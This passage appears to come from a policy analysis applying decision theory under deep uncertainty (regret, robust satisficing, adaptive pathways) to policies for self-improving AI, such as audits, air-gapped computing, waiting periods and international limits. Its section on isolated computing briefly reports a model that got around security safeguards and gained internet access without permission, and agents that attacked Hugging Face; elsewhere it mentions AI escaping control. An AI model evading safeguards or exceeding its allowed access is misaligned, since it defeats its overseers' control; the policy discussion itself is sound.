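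Regret can also hide a catastrophe that happens under every policy. If every listed policy lost 1,000 in the fast future, none of them would have any regret there, and that future would not affect the choice. This makes sense for choosing among the four policies, since they would all do equally badly in that future, but officials would get no warning that they needed a better option. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) give the example of runaway warming that makes the Earth uninhabitable. People would still call it a catastrophe if they discovered that it was already unavoidable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer to define catastrophe by a fixed threshold that does not depend on the available actions.

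A fixed limit on losses can work as a first screen. If any loss above 40 counts as catastrophic, only the immediate cap remains. If the limit is 50, both caps remain, and the officials can choose between them by regret, which favours the triggered cap. So the officials have to decide whether a cap that comes into force late in a fast acceleration would mean catastrophe or just serious damage, and people who study AI can help them decide. Somebody also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to count, because analysts could add futures so extreme that every policy would exceed the limit in at least one of them.

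### The argument for robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means preferring the policy that does acceptably over the widest range of futures, or under the widest range of probabilities. It is too new to have much of a track record, especially for decisions whose effects will take decades to appear, so Mogensen and Thorstad examine the reasoning behind it. The core of the argument goes roughly as follows:

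1. The evidence does not single out one set of probabilities.
2. The policy that is best under somebody's best guess may do badly, or even catastrophically, under other probabilities that the evidence also allows.
3. It is then unwise to base the decision on the best guess alone.
4. It is better to choose a policy that does acceptably under more of the probabilities the evidence allows.

The evidence on r fits the first two steps well. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the last two: whether relying on a best guess is unwise, and why anyone should settle for an acceptable policy instead of looking for the best one.

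Researchers in the field sometimes cite the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing as a way to end a search. A person looking for a flat sets a standard and takes the first one that meets it, which saves the effort of seeing every flat. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think this justification applies to robust decision making. The method does involve some searching for new policies, but its decision rule compares policies that have already been identified, and picking the better one takes no extra effort.

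Settling for "acceptable" can also permit inferior choices. Suppose a badly run version of the immediate cap loses 30, 25 and 25 in the three futures. It still meets the standard of "at most 30" in every future, even though the ordinary version is never worse and is better in two of them. To avoid this, Mogensen and Thorstad make robust satisficing only a necessary condition. Officials would first discard policies that are not robust enough, then choose among the rest on other grounds, including a rule against any policy if another is never worse and sometimes better.

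### The Bayesian objection

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix the probabilities, but draws a different conclusion. In a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, his advice is to form a best guess anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values". Applied to the loss table, this means choosing the policy with the smallest expected loss:

expected loss of p = the sum over all futures of (probability of f × L(p, f))

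In the Bayesian view, probabilities express how strongly a person believes something, and a rational person always has some. Its supporters point out that officials have to choose something, and that their choice will treat some futures as more important than others whether or not they write down any probabilities. Even if there is no chance that progress fizzles, the immediate cap has a smaller expected loss than the triggered cap only if the chance of the fast future is more than 29%. An official who chooses the immediate cap by the worst-case rule is therefore acting as if the chance were at least that high, perhaps without noticing.

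There is also a mathematical argument for using probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, any way of choosing that could not be improved in one future without making it worse in another is equivalent to minimising expected loss with some set of probabilities. People who ignore this can choose a policy that is worse than a mix of others. For example, reporting with preparation ties with both caps for first place under a standard of "at most 25", and no single policy beats it in all three futures. But no set of probabilities makes it the best of the four. A coin toss between the triggered cap and leaving the pace to companies would have average losses of 2.5, 25 and 72.5 in the three futures, which is better than reporting with preparation in two of them and equal in the third.

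This is a good reason to check for such policies before making a final choice, but a weaker reason to trust a best guess. The mathematics shows that some set of probabilities would justify each sensible choice, but not that the evidence supports those probabilities. If progress has a one in three chance of fizzling, the immediate cap is better when the chance of a fast acceleration is above 43%, and the triggered cap is better below that. Two officials could guess 35% and 50% from the same evidence, both follow Broome's advice, and choose different policies.

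### Using a range of probabilities

One reply to Broome is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which philosophers call using imprecise probabilities. Suppose everyone accepts a one in three chance that progress fizzles, while the evidence is consistent with any chance from 10% to 60% for the fast future. The immediate cap's expected loss is then 23.3 across that range, while the triggered cap's rises from 11.8 at 10% to 29.3 at 60%.

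Philosophers disagree about how to choose. A permissive rule allows any policy that is best under at least one probability in the range, which here allows either cap. A strict rule allows only a policy that is best under all of them, and no policy is. A cautious rule picks the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest, which here is the immediate cap. Mogensen and Thorstad object that each rule gives too much influence to one or two probabilities in the range.

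Robust satisficing looks at how much of the range finds each policy acceptable. If an expected loss of 25 is acceptable, the immediate cap passes over the whole range and the triggered cap over about 75% of it. (If the limit is 20, the immediate cap passes nowhere and the triggered cap over 47%, so the standard matters as much as before.)

### Probabilities that nobody stated

An analyst who speaks of 75% of a range has to give equal weight to equal slices of it. Those weights look very much like probabilities about probabilities, which Savage pointed out average out to a single ordinary probability. Equal weights on everything from 10% to 60% give an average of 35%, and at 35% the triggered cap has the smaller expected loss, 20.6 compared with 23.3. An official who had refused to name a probability would then be using one of 35%, which favours a different policy from the one that passed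 the test across the whole range.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reason to deny that the weights are probabilities. The weights are probabilities only if exactly one number in the range is correct and the official doesn't know which. But some philosophers hold that the right response to incomplete evidence is the range itself, so no single number in it is correct. On this view, the weights measure how much of the range makes a policy acceptable, not how likely any part of it is to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that they think a right answer exists.

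The reply does not work at all for people who count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Counting the share of futures passed is the same as scoring each pass 1 and each fail 0 and averaging the scores with equal weights. The operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues noted this about their own measure of robustness in 1972.

The way analysts divide up the futures can therefore decide the result. Suppose they split the fast future into one that begins this decade and one that begins in the next, with the same losses in both. The immediate cap's average loss falls to 22.5 and the triggered cap's rises to 26.3, so the immediate cap now wins under equal weights, even though nothing about AI has changed. Under a standard of "at most 20", the two caps were tied at two futures out of three, and the split breaks that tie in favor of the immediate cap.

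This kind of splitting doesn't affect the worst-case and regret rules, but they depend heavily on which futures are on the list. Without the fast future, both rules favour the triggered cap. So the charge seems right that choosing the futures involves judgements about what is likely, or at least about what is worth taking seriously. Publishing the list lets critics change it, but they can also change a published probability, so Bayesians can fairly claim the same advantage.

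### How the list of options changes regret

A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a complete ban on automated research, with losses of 60, 50 and 10. The smallest loss in the fast future falls from 20 to 10, so the triggered cap's largest regret rises from 25 to 35. The immediate cap's largest regret stays at 30, which is now the lowest, so the immediate cap is chosen instead. The ban has a largest regret of 60, so nobody using this rule would choose it, but adding it changes the choice between the other two. An adviser who privately favoured the immediate cap could add the ban to get this result.

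Adding a policy can affect more than the final ranking. Helgeson notes that if a study defines failure by regret, a new policy can change which futures count as failures for the existing ones. Scenario discovery would then find different conditions for failure, and the analysts would have to repeat it whenever someone thought of a new policy.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the problem to vote-splitting. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination and its supporters divide evenly, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. A rule that counts how often each policy does best has the same flaw. If officials listed a dozen triggered caps with slightly different triggers, each would take wins from the others. When voters can approve of as many options as they like, similar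 options don't take votes from each other. Satisficing works like this kind of vote, provided that the standard for approval is fixed. A standard based on regret isn't fixed, because it changes whenever someone adds an option that does better than all the others in some future.

RAND's 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* defends regret on the grounds that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight than the problem of irrelevant options. But looking foolish later is a real concern for ministers, who may have to explain to an inquiry why they passed over a better policy. They could settle the list of serious options before calculating regrets, then check whether adding or removing any one of them changes the winner. The voting comparison doesn't prove that satisficing is right, because other ways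 of counting votes need no threshold for approval. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the emphasis on "good enough".

### Setting up the table

Helgeson argues that methods for deep uncertainty contribute most before anyone applies a decision rule. Decision theorists usually begin with a finished table of policies, futures and results, and ask how to choose a policy from it. Methods such as robust decision making mostly help people build that table, by suggesting new policies and finding useful ways to divide up the futures. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) likewise describes robust decision making as a set of concepts, processes and tools rather than a rule for finding the right answer. This only partly weakens the philosophical objections, because researchers in the field also recommend robust satisficing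 as a way to choose.

Helgeson's main example is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners decided that the system should have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year. They then calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would take it below that level if they built nothing new. This divided all possible climates into two groups, "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the "too dry" group was.

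This simple grouping counts reliabilities of 90% and 30% alike as "too dry", although a city would experience them very differently. The groups can also mix successes and failures, as a box with a density below 100% does. In a California water study that Helgeson describes, the policy met its goal in 39% of the simulated futures in a failure group labelled "Rapid Growth".

The analysis may also be biased towards the policy that the analysts start from, because the dividing line shows where that policy fails and may be a poor guide to where the others fail. For a triggered cap with a one-year lag, the natural line is at an r of about 1.36. But the main weakness of an immediate cap is that it holds back research when progress was going to fizzle anyway, and a line at 1.36 puts an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.3 in the same group. The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis from several starting policies.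 Helgeson observes that this fits awkwardly with decision theorists' tendency to assume that careful thought will lead to a single correct description of a problem. For a government whose advisers disagree about AI, several descriptions are probably more useful than one.

### Bringing in probabilities at the end

The two sides come closest to agreeing when analysts compare the options first and bring in probabilities afterward. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what people would have to believe to reject one option and choose another. In their study of terrorism insurance, they expressed the likelihood of a very large attack as a multiple of the estimate from Risk Management Solutions, a company that advises insurers. Members of Congress who distrusted the company's estimate could see how wrong it would have to be to change the choice of option.

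David Robalino and Robert Lempert did this with two probabilities at once in a study of climate policy, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main example. The probabilities were the chance of severe climate damage and the chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about how new technology spreads. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of both in a varied set of 1,611 futures, then plotted which policy was better for each pair of probabilities. The combination was better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or high. Readers could find the better policy for their own beliefs without giving an exact number for either probability.

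The same calculation for the two caps gives the chance of a fast acceleration above which the immediate cap has the smaller expected loss.

| Chance that progress fizzles | Chance of a fast acceleration needed, original losses | Chance needed if losses in the fast future are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 4% |
| 20% | 37% | 5% |
| 40% | 46% | 6% |
| 60% | Never | 7% |

Officials who use the original losses have to decide whether a fast acceleration is roughly as likely as not. Those who think the losses from one would be ten times as large only have to decide whether its chance is above about 5%, and many of them would find that easy. Two people who seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress may actually disagree about how bad a loss of control would be. To find such cases, Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with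 deep uncertainty*, proposes testing which combinations of ethical and factual views change the ranking of the options.

A Bayesian can accept all of this as a way of checking how much a best guess matters. Disagreement remains only when the range of reasonable probabilities spans the threshold, as 10% to 60% does here. Broome would still choose by his best guess, while a supporter of imprecise probabilities might consider both caps permissible.

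Before settling that argument, the officials could look for a better policy. Suppose an earlier trigger reduced the triggered cap's loss in the fast future from 45 to 30, but more false alarms raised its loss from 5 to 8 if progress fizzles. The triggered cap would then match or beat the immediate cap in every column of the results table. With a one in three chance of fizzling, it would also have the smaller expected loss whatever the chance of a fast acceleration. But if the losses in the fast future were multiplied by ten, the immediate cap would still have the smaller maximum regret, at 30 compared with 100 for the triggered cap.

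## Which AI policies hold up across different futures

Nobody appears to have calculated a table of losses for the policies now under debate. Researchers have simulated a few ways of slowing AI research, mostly in a single model. Judgements about the other policies rest on argument and expert opinion.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are robust across scenarios, even if advanced AI comes from a completely different kind of technology. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if it arrives early, such as imposing strict safety requirements now, or only if it arrives late, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs.

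A policy for self-improving AI has to hold up across different arrival dates and speeds of progress after automation. It also has to work if rivals don't cooperate or if governments misuse the powers it gives them.

### Reporting and outside audits

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report figures about their AI research. Some figures would help to show how likely an intelligence explosion is, such as how a company divides its research spending among human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. Others would help to detect the start of one, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI. Companies would also report incidents and describe how they supervise their research systems. Existing laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report.

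Outsiders would then have to check the reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes "embedded evaluators", independent experts with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, criticises much of Amodei's programme but supports making such evaluators compulsory.

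Reporting is most useful if progress speeds up slowly, because officials then have months or years to act on what they learn. In a fast acceleration, it helps only if the reports are frequent and someone has the power to act on them. If progress fizzles, companies will have spent staff time on paperwork and risked leaks of trade secrets, but the reports would show that r was low, so the government could drop more expensive plans.

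Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, so a reporting rule could protect them from competition. Chan and colleagues would reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to companies with the most capable research systems. Chan's co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which such rules would cover. Evaluators could also become too close to a company they see every day, especially if it pays them or can end their access.

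The main dispute in the United States is over whether AI safeguards should be mandatory. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the companies' part of the deal as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Relying on companies to police themselves does little harm if AI progress stalls. If progress accelerates quickly, however, the leading company would have the most to gain from ignoring the accord.

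A compulsory law could also backfire if Congress passed a weak one that barred states from setting stricter rules. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that most state laws can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

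### Public expertise and testing

Someone in government has to understand the reports. Sarma and colleagues' list of robust investments includes expertise, testing capacity, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. These institutions don't depend on one kind of AI, so they would remain useful if the technology changed.

Companies' own test results are a poor substitute for public testing. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a Llama model to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different one. Outside testers often measure much lower scores than developers report. Public testing also needs steady funding, because leading tests often become too easy within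 two years.

If self-improvement stalls, a government will still need people who can judge whether an AI system is safe to use in a hospital or helps criminals break into computers. Those people could be working on something else, but their work on AI wouldn't be wasted. A fast, early acceleration is harder to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend may not be finished in time. So a policy that holds up whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 may still fail if it arrives in 2027.

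Testers also need access to systems before release, which companies can refuse unless the law requires it. A tester who hopes to work for one of these companies may be reluctant to publish bad news about it, so governments might need rules on moving between testing jobs and company jobs.

### Isolated computing

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to run some automated research on isolated computers, for example on "air-gapped" networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for anyone to steal a model or for an AI system to escape human control.

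Isolating AI systems would be useful even if self-improvement stalled, because accidents already happen at today's pace. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated, so someone has to keep testing the isolation rather than rely on a company's assurances.

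The main drawback of isolation is inconvenience, because research systems use outside software, data and websites, and staff would have to copy and check whatever the systems needed. A company that did this alone would fall somewhat behind less careful rivals. Isolation also doesn't slow progress inside the network, and in a fast acceleration it might give a very small group sole access to extremely powerful systems. It therefore needs to be combined with outside auditors, because without them it will reduce the risk of escape but increase the risk of a secret concentration of power.

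### Slowing the pace

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

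Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation. Besides risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, he wants a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. In the details Lifland quotes, a company that finishes a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait.

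Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate to estimate what these measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

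| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
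| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions, and he suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak evidence, because they used versions of the same model. His estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under the actual proposal, a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own.

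The simple growth model roughly estimates how much such delays would help. With β = 1 and g = 1.1, safeguards that take two years from full automation are ready before the pace reaches tenfold only if r is at most about 1.4. A waiting period that gave the government four extra months would raise that limit to about 1.5, and an extra year would raise it to about 1.8. With two extra years, the safeguards would always be ready in time. A few days would make no visible difference. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could therefore change the outcome in many futures, but nothing he has announced would provide it.

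A waiting period also limits how many rounds of self-improvement fit into a year. A 60-day wait allows six rounds, so to sustain ten times today's pace, each round would have to make software about six times as efficient. With a 90-day wait, each round would need a roughly 15-fold gain. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, a gain of about 1.5-fold would be enough, so it would hardly restrain a fast acceleration.

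The proposal has an advantage over a fixed cap if self-improvement fizzles. Companies would then produce few models that were significantly more capable than the last, so the wait would rarely apply. A cap on computing power for automated research would keep restricting them until somebody removed it.

Critics who fear a fast acceleration consider all of this much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car, and Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland would prefer a cap on research computing, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Under the AI Futures Project's longer plan, described in Axios'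 *First look* (2026), governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, force companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and doesn't want to lose the technology's benefits. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. Lifland also thinks the lead is short, but he concludes that if safety research needs many years, no country can gain enough time alone, so the United States must seek an agreement. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, a slowdown among democratic countries might be almost enough. Much of their disagreement depends on how long it takes to learn to control very capable AI, a question the growth models do not cover.

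According to Lotz, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed another kind of limit, an evolving one on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. This would address the danger directly if anyone could measure the gap, but AI can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at other tasks, so regulators would have to decide which abilities count.

A government with the power to block models could use it against companies it dislikes. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of measuring these risks is so immature, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own products.

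### The case against early restrictions

People who expect slow, ordinary progress think the drawbacks of these powers outweigh the benefits. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* quotes their argument to dispute it. They argue that hospitals and other users adopt new technology slowly when mistakes are dangerous, and that regulators already strictly limit the speed of adoption. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union has rules for high-risk AI. On this view, the rules may already be too burdensome.

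On this view, society will have time to notice problems and fix them. Chan and colleagues accept part of the argument, noting that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. The survey in which nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI also fits this view.

Early rules can do lasting damage in such a world. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms from these rules are spread out, appear late and are hard to measure, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. A disaster that follows too little preparation is much easier to see. Officials may therefore exaggerate the value of caution, and "better safe than sorry" can justify almost any amount of spending.

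The AI Futures Project replies that powerful organisations do not always wait for evidence of safety, citing an untested update to a very influential website. One example doesn't refute a claim about how most hospitals behave. The larger problem with the argument is that slow adoption in hospitals doesn't show that AI research will be slow, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without a regulator's approval.

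The argument is therefore stronger against early restrictions on the use of AI across the economy than against monitoring inside a few laboratories. It also supports matching each policy to the evidence it needs, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. They would base security measures on a model's demonstrated capabilities, even before its release, and assume that advanced AI arrives early. Help for displaced workers could wait for signs of displacement, but the unemployment insurance and retraining schemes would need to be prepared years ahead because job losses could be sudden.

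### Resilience without slowing down

A government could also prepare for fast progress without trying to control its speed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than race to be first or restrict the pace. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can survive a rival's temporary advantage has less reason to panic or attack when it falls behind.

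Building resilience also works well if AI progress stalls. More secure computer networks also stop ordinary hackers, and the better medical countermeasures that Chan and colleagues want against AI-designed diseases could help against natural ones. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is also a competitive advantage. He compares AI competition to a marathon in which each country's standing depends on the benefits it accumulates, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country with the most advanced system could still lose.

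Resilience measures protect least against faults inside the laboratory. A stronger electricity grid does not help a company notice that its AI system is corrupting its successor. If AI progress accelerates quickly, attackers might also find weaknesses faster than thousands of hospitals and water companies could repair them, and vaccines would still take time to make. Advocates of a long pause would object that no society can be made resilient to a permanent loss of control.

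Money for resilience can go to industries that do little to improve it, because almost any industry can describe a subsidy as an investment in resilience. Governments can reduce this problem by paying for tested results, such as a hospital restoring its systems quickly after a simulated attack. A rival may also mistake new defences against its weapons for preparations to attack.

### Agreements and threats between countries

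International agreements could slow AI progress for much longer than one country could alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The plan relies heavily on verification because the two governments don't trust each other.

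In a fast acceleration, a working agreement would protect the world better than any of the national policies. If self-improvement fizzled, the agreement would sacrifice a lot of progress, because progress would then depend more on the larger training runs it restricts. It would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips in a large data centre, but research may consist of a few people changing some code. If one member secretly broke the agreement while the others obeyed it, the result could be worse than having no agreement.

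Countries could also rely on threats instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project. This doesn't require the rival's consent, but each side has to see what the other is doing and agree roughly on what would justify an attack. If AI progress accelerated very quickly, there might be no time to find out what a rival was doing. If progress was about to stall, a country might start a conflict over a danger that didn't exist. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr therefore recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

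Slowing down may not make relations safer either. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so faster development could improve stability. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition makes disaster more likely. Kreps's argument counts against a slowdown that leaves each side guessing, but less against one with inspections, because inspections would also reduce the uncertainty.

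Some measures require little sacrifice in any future. The United States and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Both countries have to answer the hotline for it to work, but neither has to slow AI development first. Research on how to verify an agreement would also keep that option open for a government that is not ready to sign one.

### Emergency plans and checks on power

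RAND has run crisis exercises in which participants had to respond to a serious AI incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan before such a crisis began. This is evidence of what participants felt they lacked, but it doesn't show that a plan would have worked.

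Emergency plans cost little to write, and a government can reuse parts of them for other cyber emergencies if self-improvement stalls. They fail if the government doesn't actually have the staff, equipment or legal powers they rely on. A larger risk is that a government with the power to shut down a data centre in an emergency might declare an emergency to silence a critic or help a favoured company. Time limits, court review and a requirement to publish the evidence afterwards would make this harder, though court review before a shutdown could take too long if AI progress accelerates quickly.

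Chan and colleagues also recommend safeguards against the government's own use of AI. Governments could buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, publish key information about their own systems and require those systems to follow the law. Citizens and civil society groups could get timely access to AI that helps them detect and challenge abuses. These measures would be worth having in an ordinary future, since governments already use AI. They would have to be in place before a fast acceleration, because an official who already controlled the best systems would have little reason to accept new limits.

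Giving many groups access to advanced AI spreads power, but it can conflict with other safeguards because it also increases the chance that somebody misuses or steals the AI. A waiting period that applies only to new models might reduce this conflict by giving outsiders more time to catch up with the laboratories.

### Whether any policy has no regrets

Advocates sometimes call preparation a "no regrets" policy, meaning that nobody would be sorry to have done it. Strictly, a no-regrets policy must be at least as good as every alternative in every future, and few of these policies are. If AI progress stalls, a government that did nothing will have saved money, so every policy with a net cost will have some regret.

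Public expertise, stronger infrastructure and better medical countermeasures come closest to being no-regret policies, because their benefits for ordinary problems would probably justify them. Reporting, isolated computing and emergency plans are better described as low-regret. Their direct costs are modest if AI progress slows, but they can protect incumbents, increase secrecy or create powers that a later government abuses. The risk of abuse would remain in a slowdown and might even grow, because the public would watch less closely. Long pauses and tight caps on computing have the highest regret if progress is slow, but may have the lowest if it is fast.

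Most of the low-regret policies also work without cooperation from abroad. A country can train its own experts, repair its own networks and limit its own officials. If it leads its rivals, it can also impose a short waiting period without falling behind, although a single company could wait only a few months. Caps that outlast the lead require rivals to accept similar limits, as does an international agreement. Slowing a fast acceleration for long therefore depends on other countries, because the policies that a government can safely adopt alone mostly don't slow it.

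The ratings in the table below are judgements based on these arguments, and a simulation could overturn some of them. People who give more or less weight to delay or the abuse of power would also rate some entries differently.

| Policy | Progress fizzles | Progress speeds up slowly | Progress speeds up fast | If rivals do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside audits | Low cost, and useful evidence of the slowdown | Does well | Helps only if reports are frequent and officials can act | Works at home |
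| Public expertise and testing | Useful anyway | Does well | May not be ready in time | Works |
| Isolated computing | Modest cost, prevents accidents | Does well | Makes escape harder, does not slow progress | Works, with some competitive cost |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Low cost | Gains some time | Gains months, probably not enough | Affordable within a country's lead |
| Long pauses and tight caps on computing | Highest cost | Gains time, with large delays to benefits | Does best if companies obey | Fails once the lead is gone |
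| Resilience | Useful anyway | Does well | Weak against loss of control | Works |
| Verified international limits | High cost | Gains time, with large delays to benefits | Does best if verification works | Fails |
| Threats of sabotage | Risk of a needless conflict | May deter a race | Little time to detect and respond | Needs no consent, but rivals must believe the threat |
| Emergency plans | Low cost, unless officials abuse the powers | Does well | Helps only if staff and legal powers are ready | Works at home |
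| Checks on government use of AI | Useful anyway | Does well | Helps only if already in place | Works at home |

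## Arranging policies into adaptive pathways

A government can start with a cheap policy and decide in advance what would make it switch to a stricter one that can slow a fast acceleration. The stricter policy has to be available when that moment comes, so much of the planning involves preparing laws, tools and staff before the government needs them.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two older planning methods in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which they call Adaptive Policymaking, protects a single plan against failure. Adaptation pathways show the order in which policies can follow one another.

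### Protecting a basic policy

Dynamic Adaptive Planning adds eight kinds of action to a basic policy. Planners take four kinds immediately and prepare the other four for when a signpost reaches its trigger. The table applies all eight to an illustrative rule requiring AI companies to report every quarter how much of their research is done by AI.

| Kind of action | When | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
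| Mitigating | Now | Reduce a harm the policy will probably cause | Spare small companies most of the paperwork |
| Hedging | Now | Guard against a harm it might cause | Store the reports on isolated computers in case of theft |
| Seizing | Now | Use an opportunity that will probably arise | Train new officials on the first reports |
| Shaping | Now | Make success more likely | Fund research on checking companies' figures |
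| Defensive | After a trigger | Protect the policy without changing it | Clarify a term that companies interpret differently |
| Corrective | After a trigger | Adjust the policy | Move from quarterly to monthly reports |
| Capitalising | After a trigger | Use a new opportunity to improve results | Adopt a better measuring tool |
| Reassessment | After a trigger | Start again when a key assumption has failed | Rethink the rule if most research moves abroad |

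The method gives no guidance on how to find a policy's weaknesses, what order to take the actions in, or when to guard against a problem immediately instead of watching for it. Scenario discovery helps with finding weaknesses, and pathways help with ordering the actions.

### Drawing the map of routes

Haasnoot and colleagues describe ten steps for the combined method, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. They amount to six tasks:

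1. State the goals as measurable targets and list the main uncertainties.
2. Find each policy's adaptation tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer meets the goals.
3. List the policies that could replace it at that point, leaving out any that don't work.
4. Draw the possible routes and pick a few that suit people with different values.
5. Choose the first actions, including some whose only purpose is to keep later policies available.
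6. Set up monitoring, and start the next policy when a signpost reaches its trigger.

A tipping point is a condition, such as half a metre of sea level rise. Planners call the date when it arrives the policy's sell-by date, and this date differs from one future to another. Haasnoot and colleagues need only a rough estimate of it, such as about 50 years, with 40 as the earliest and 60 as the latest.

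The finished map looks like a metro map. Each policy is a line, a tipping point is the end of a line, and interchanges show where planners can change to another policy. In one simple example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four policies could replace it. Two work for the next century in every climate scenario. A third lasts only about five years. The fourth lasts a century in all scenarios but one, where planners would have to change again. All nine resulting routes meet the minimum standard, and a scorecard compares their costs and side effects.

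### Fresh water in the Rhine delta

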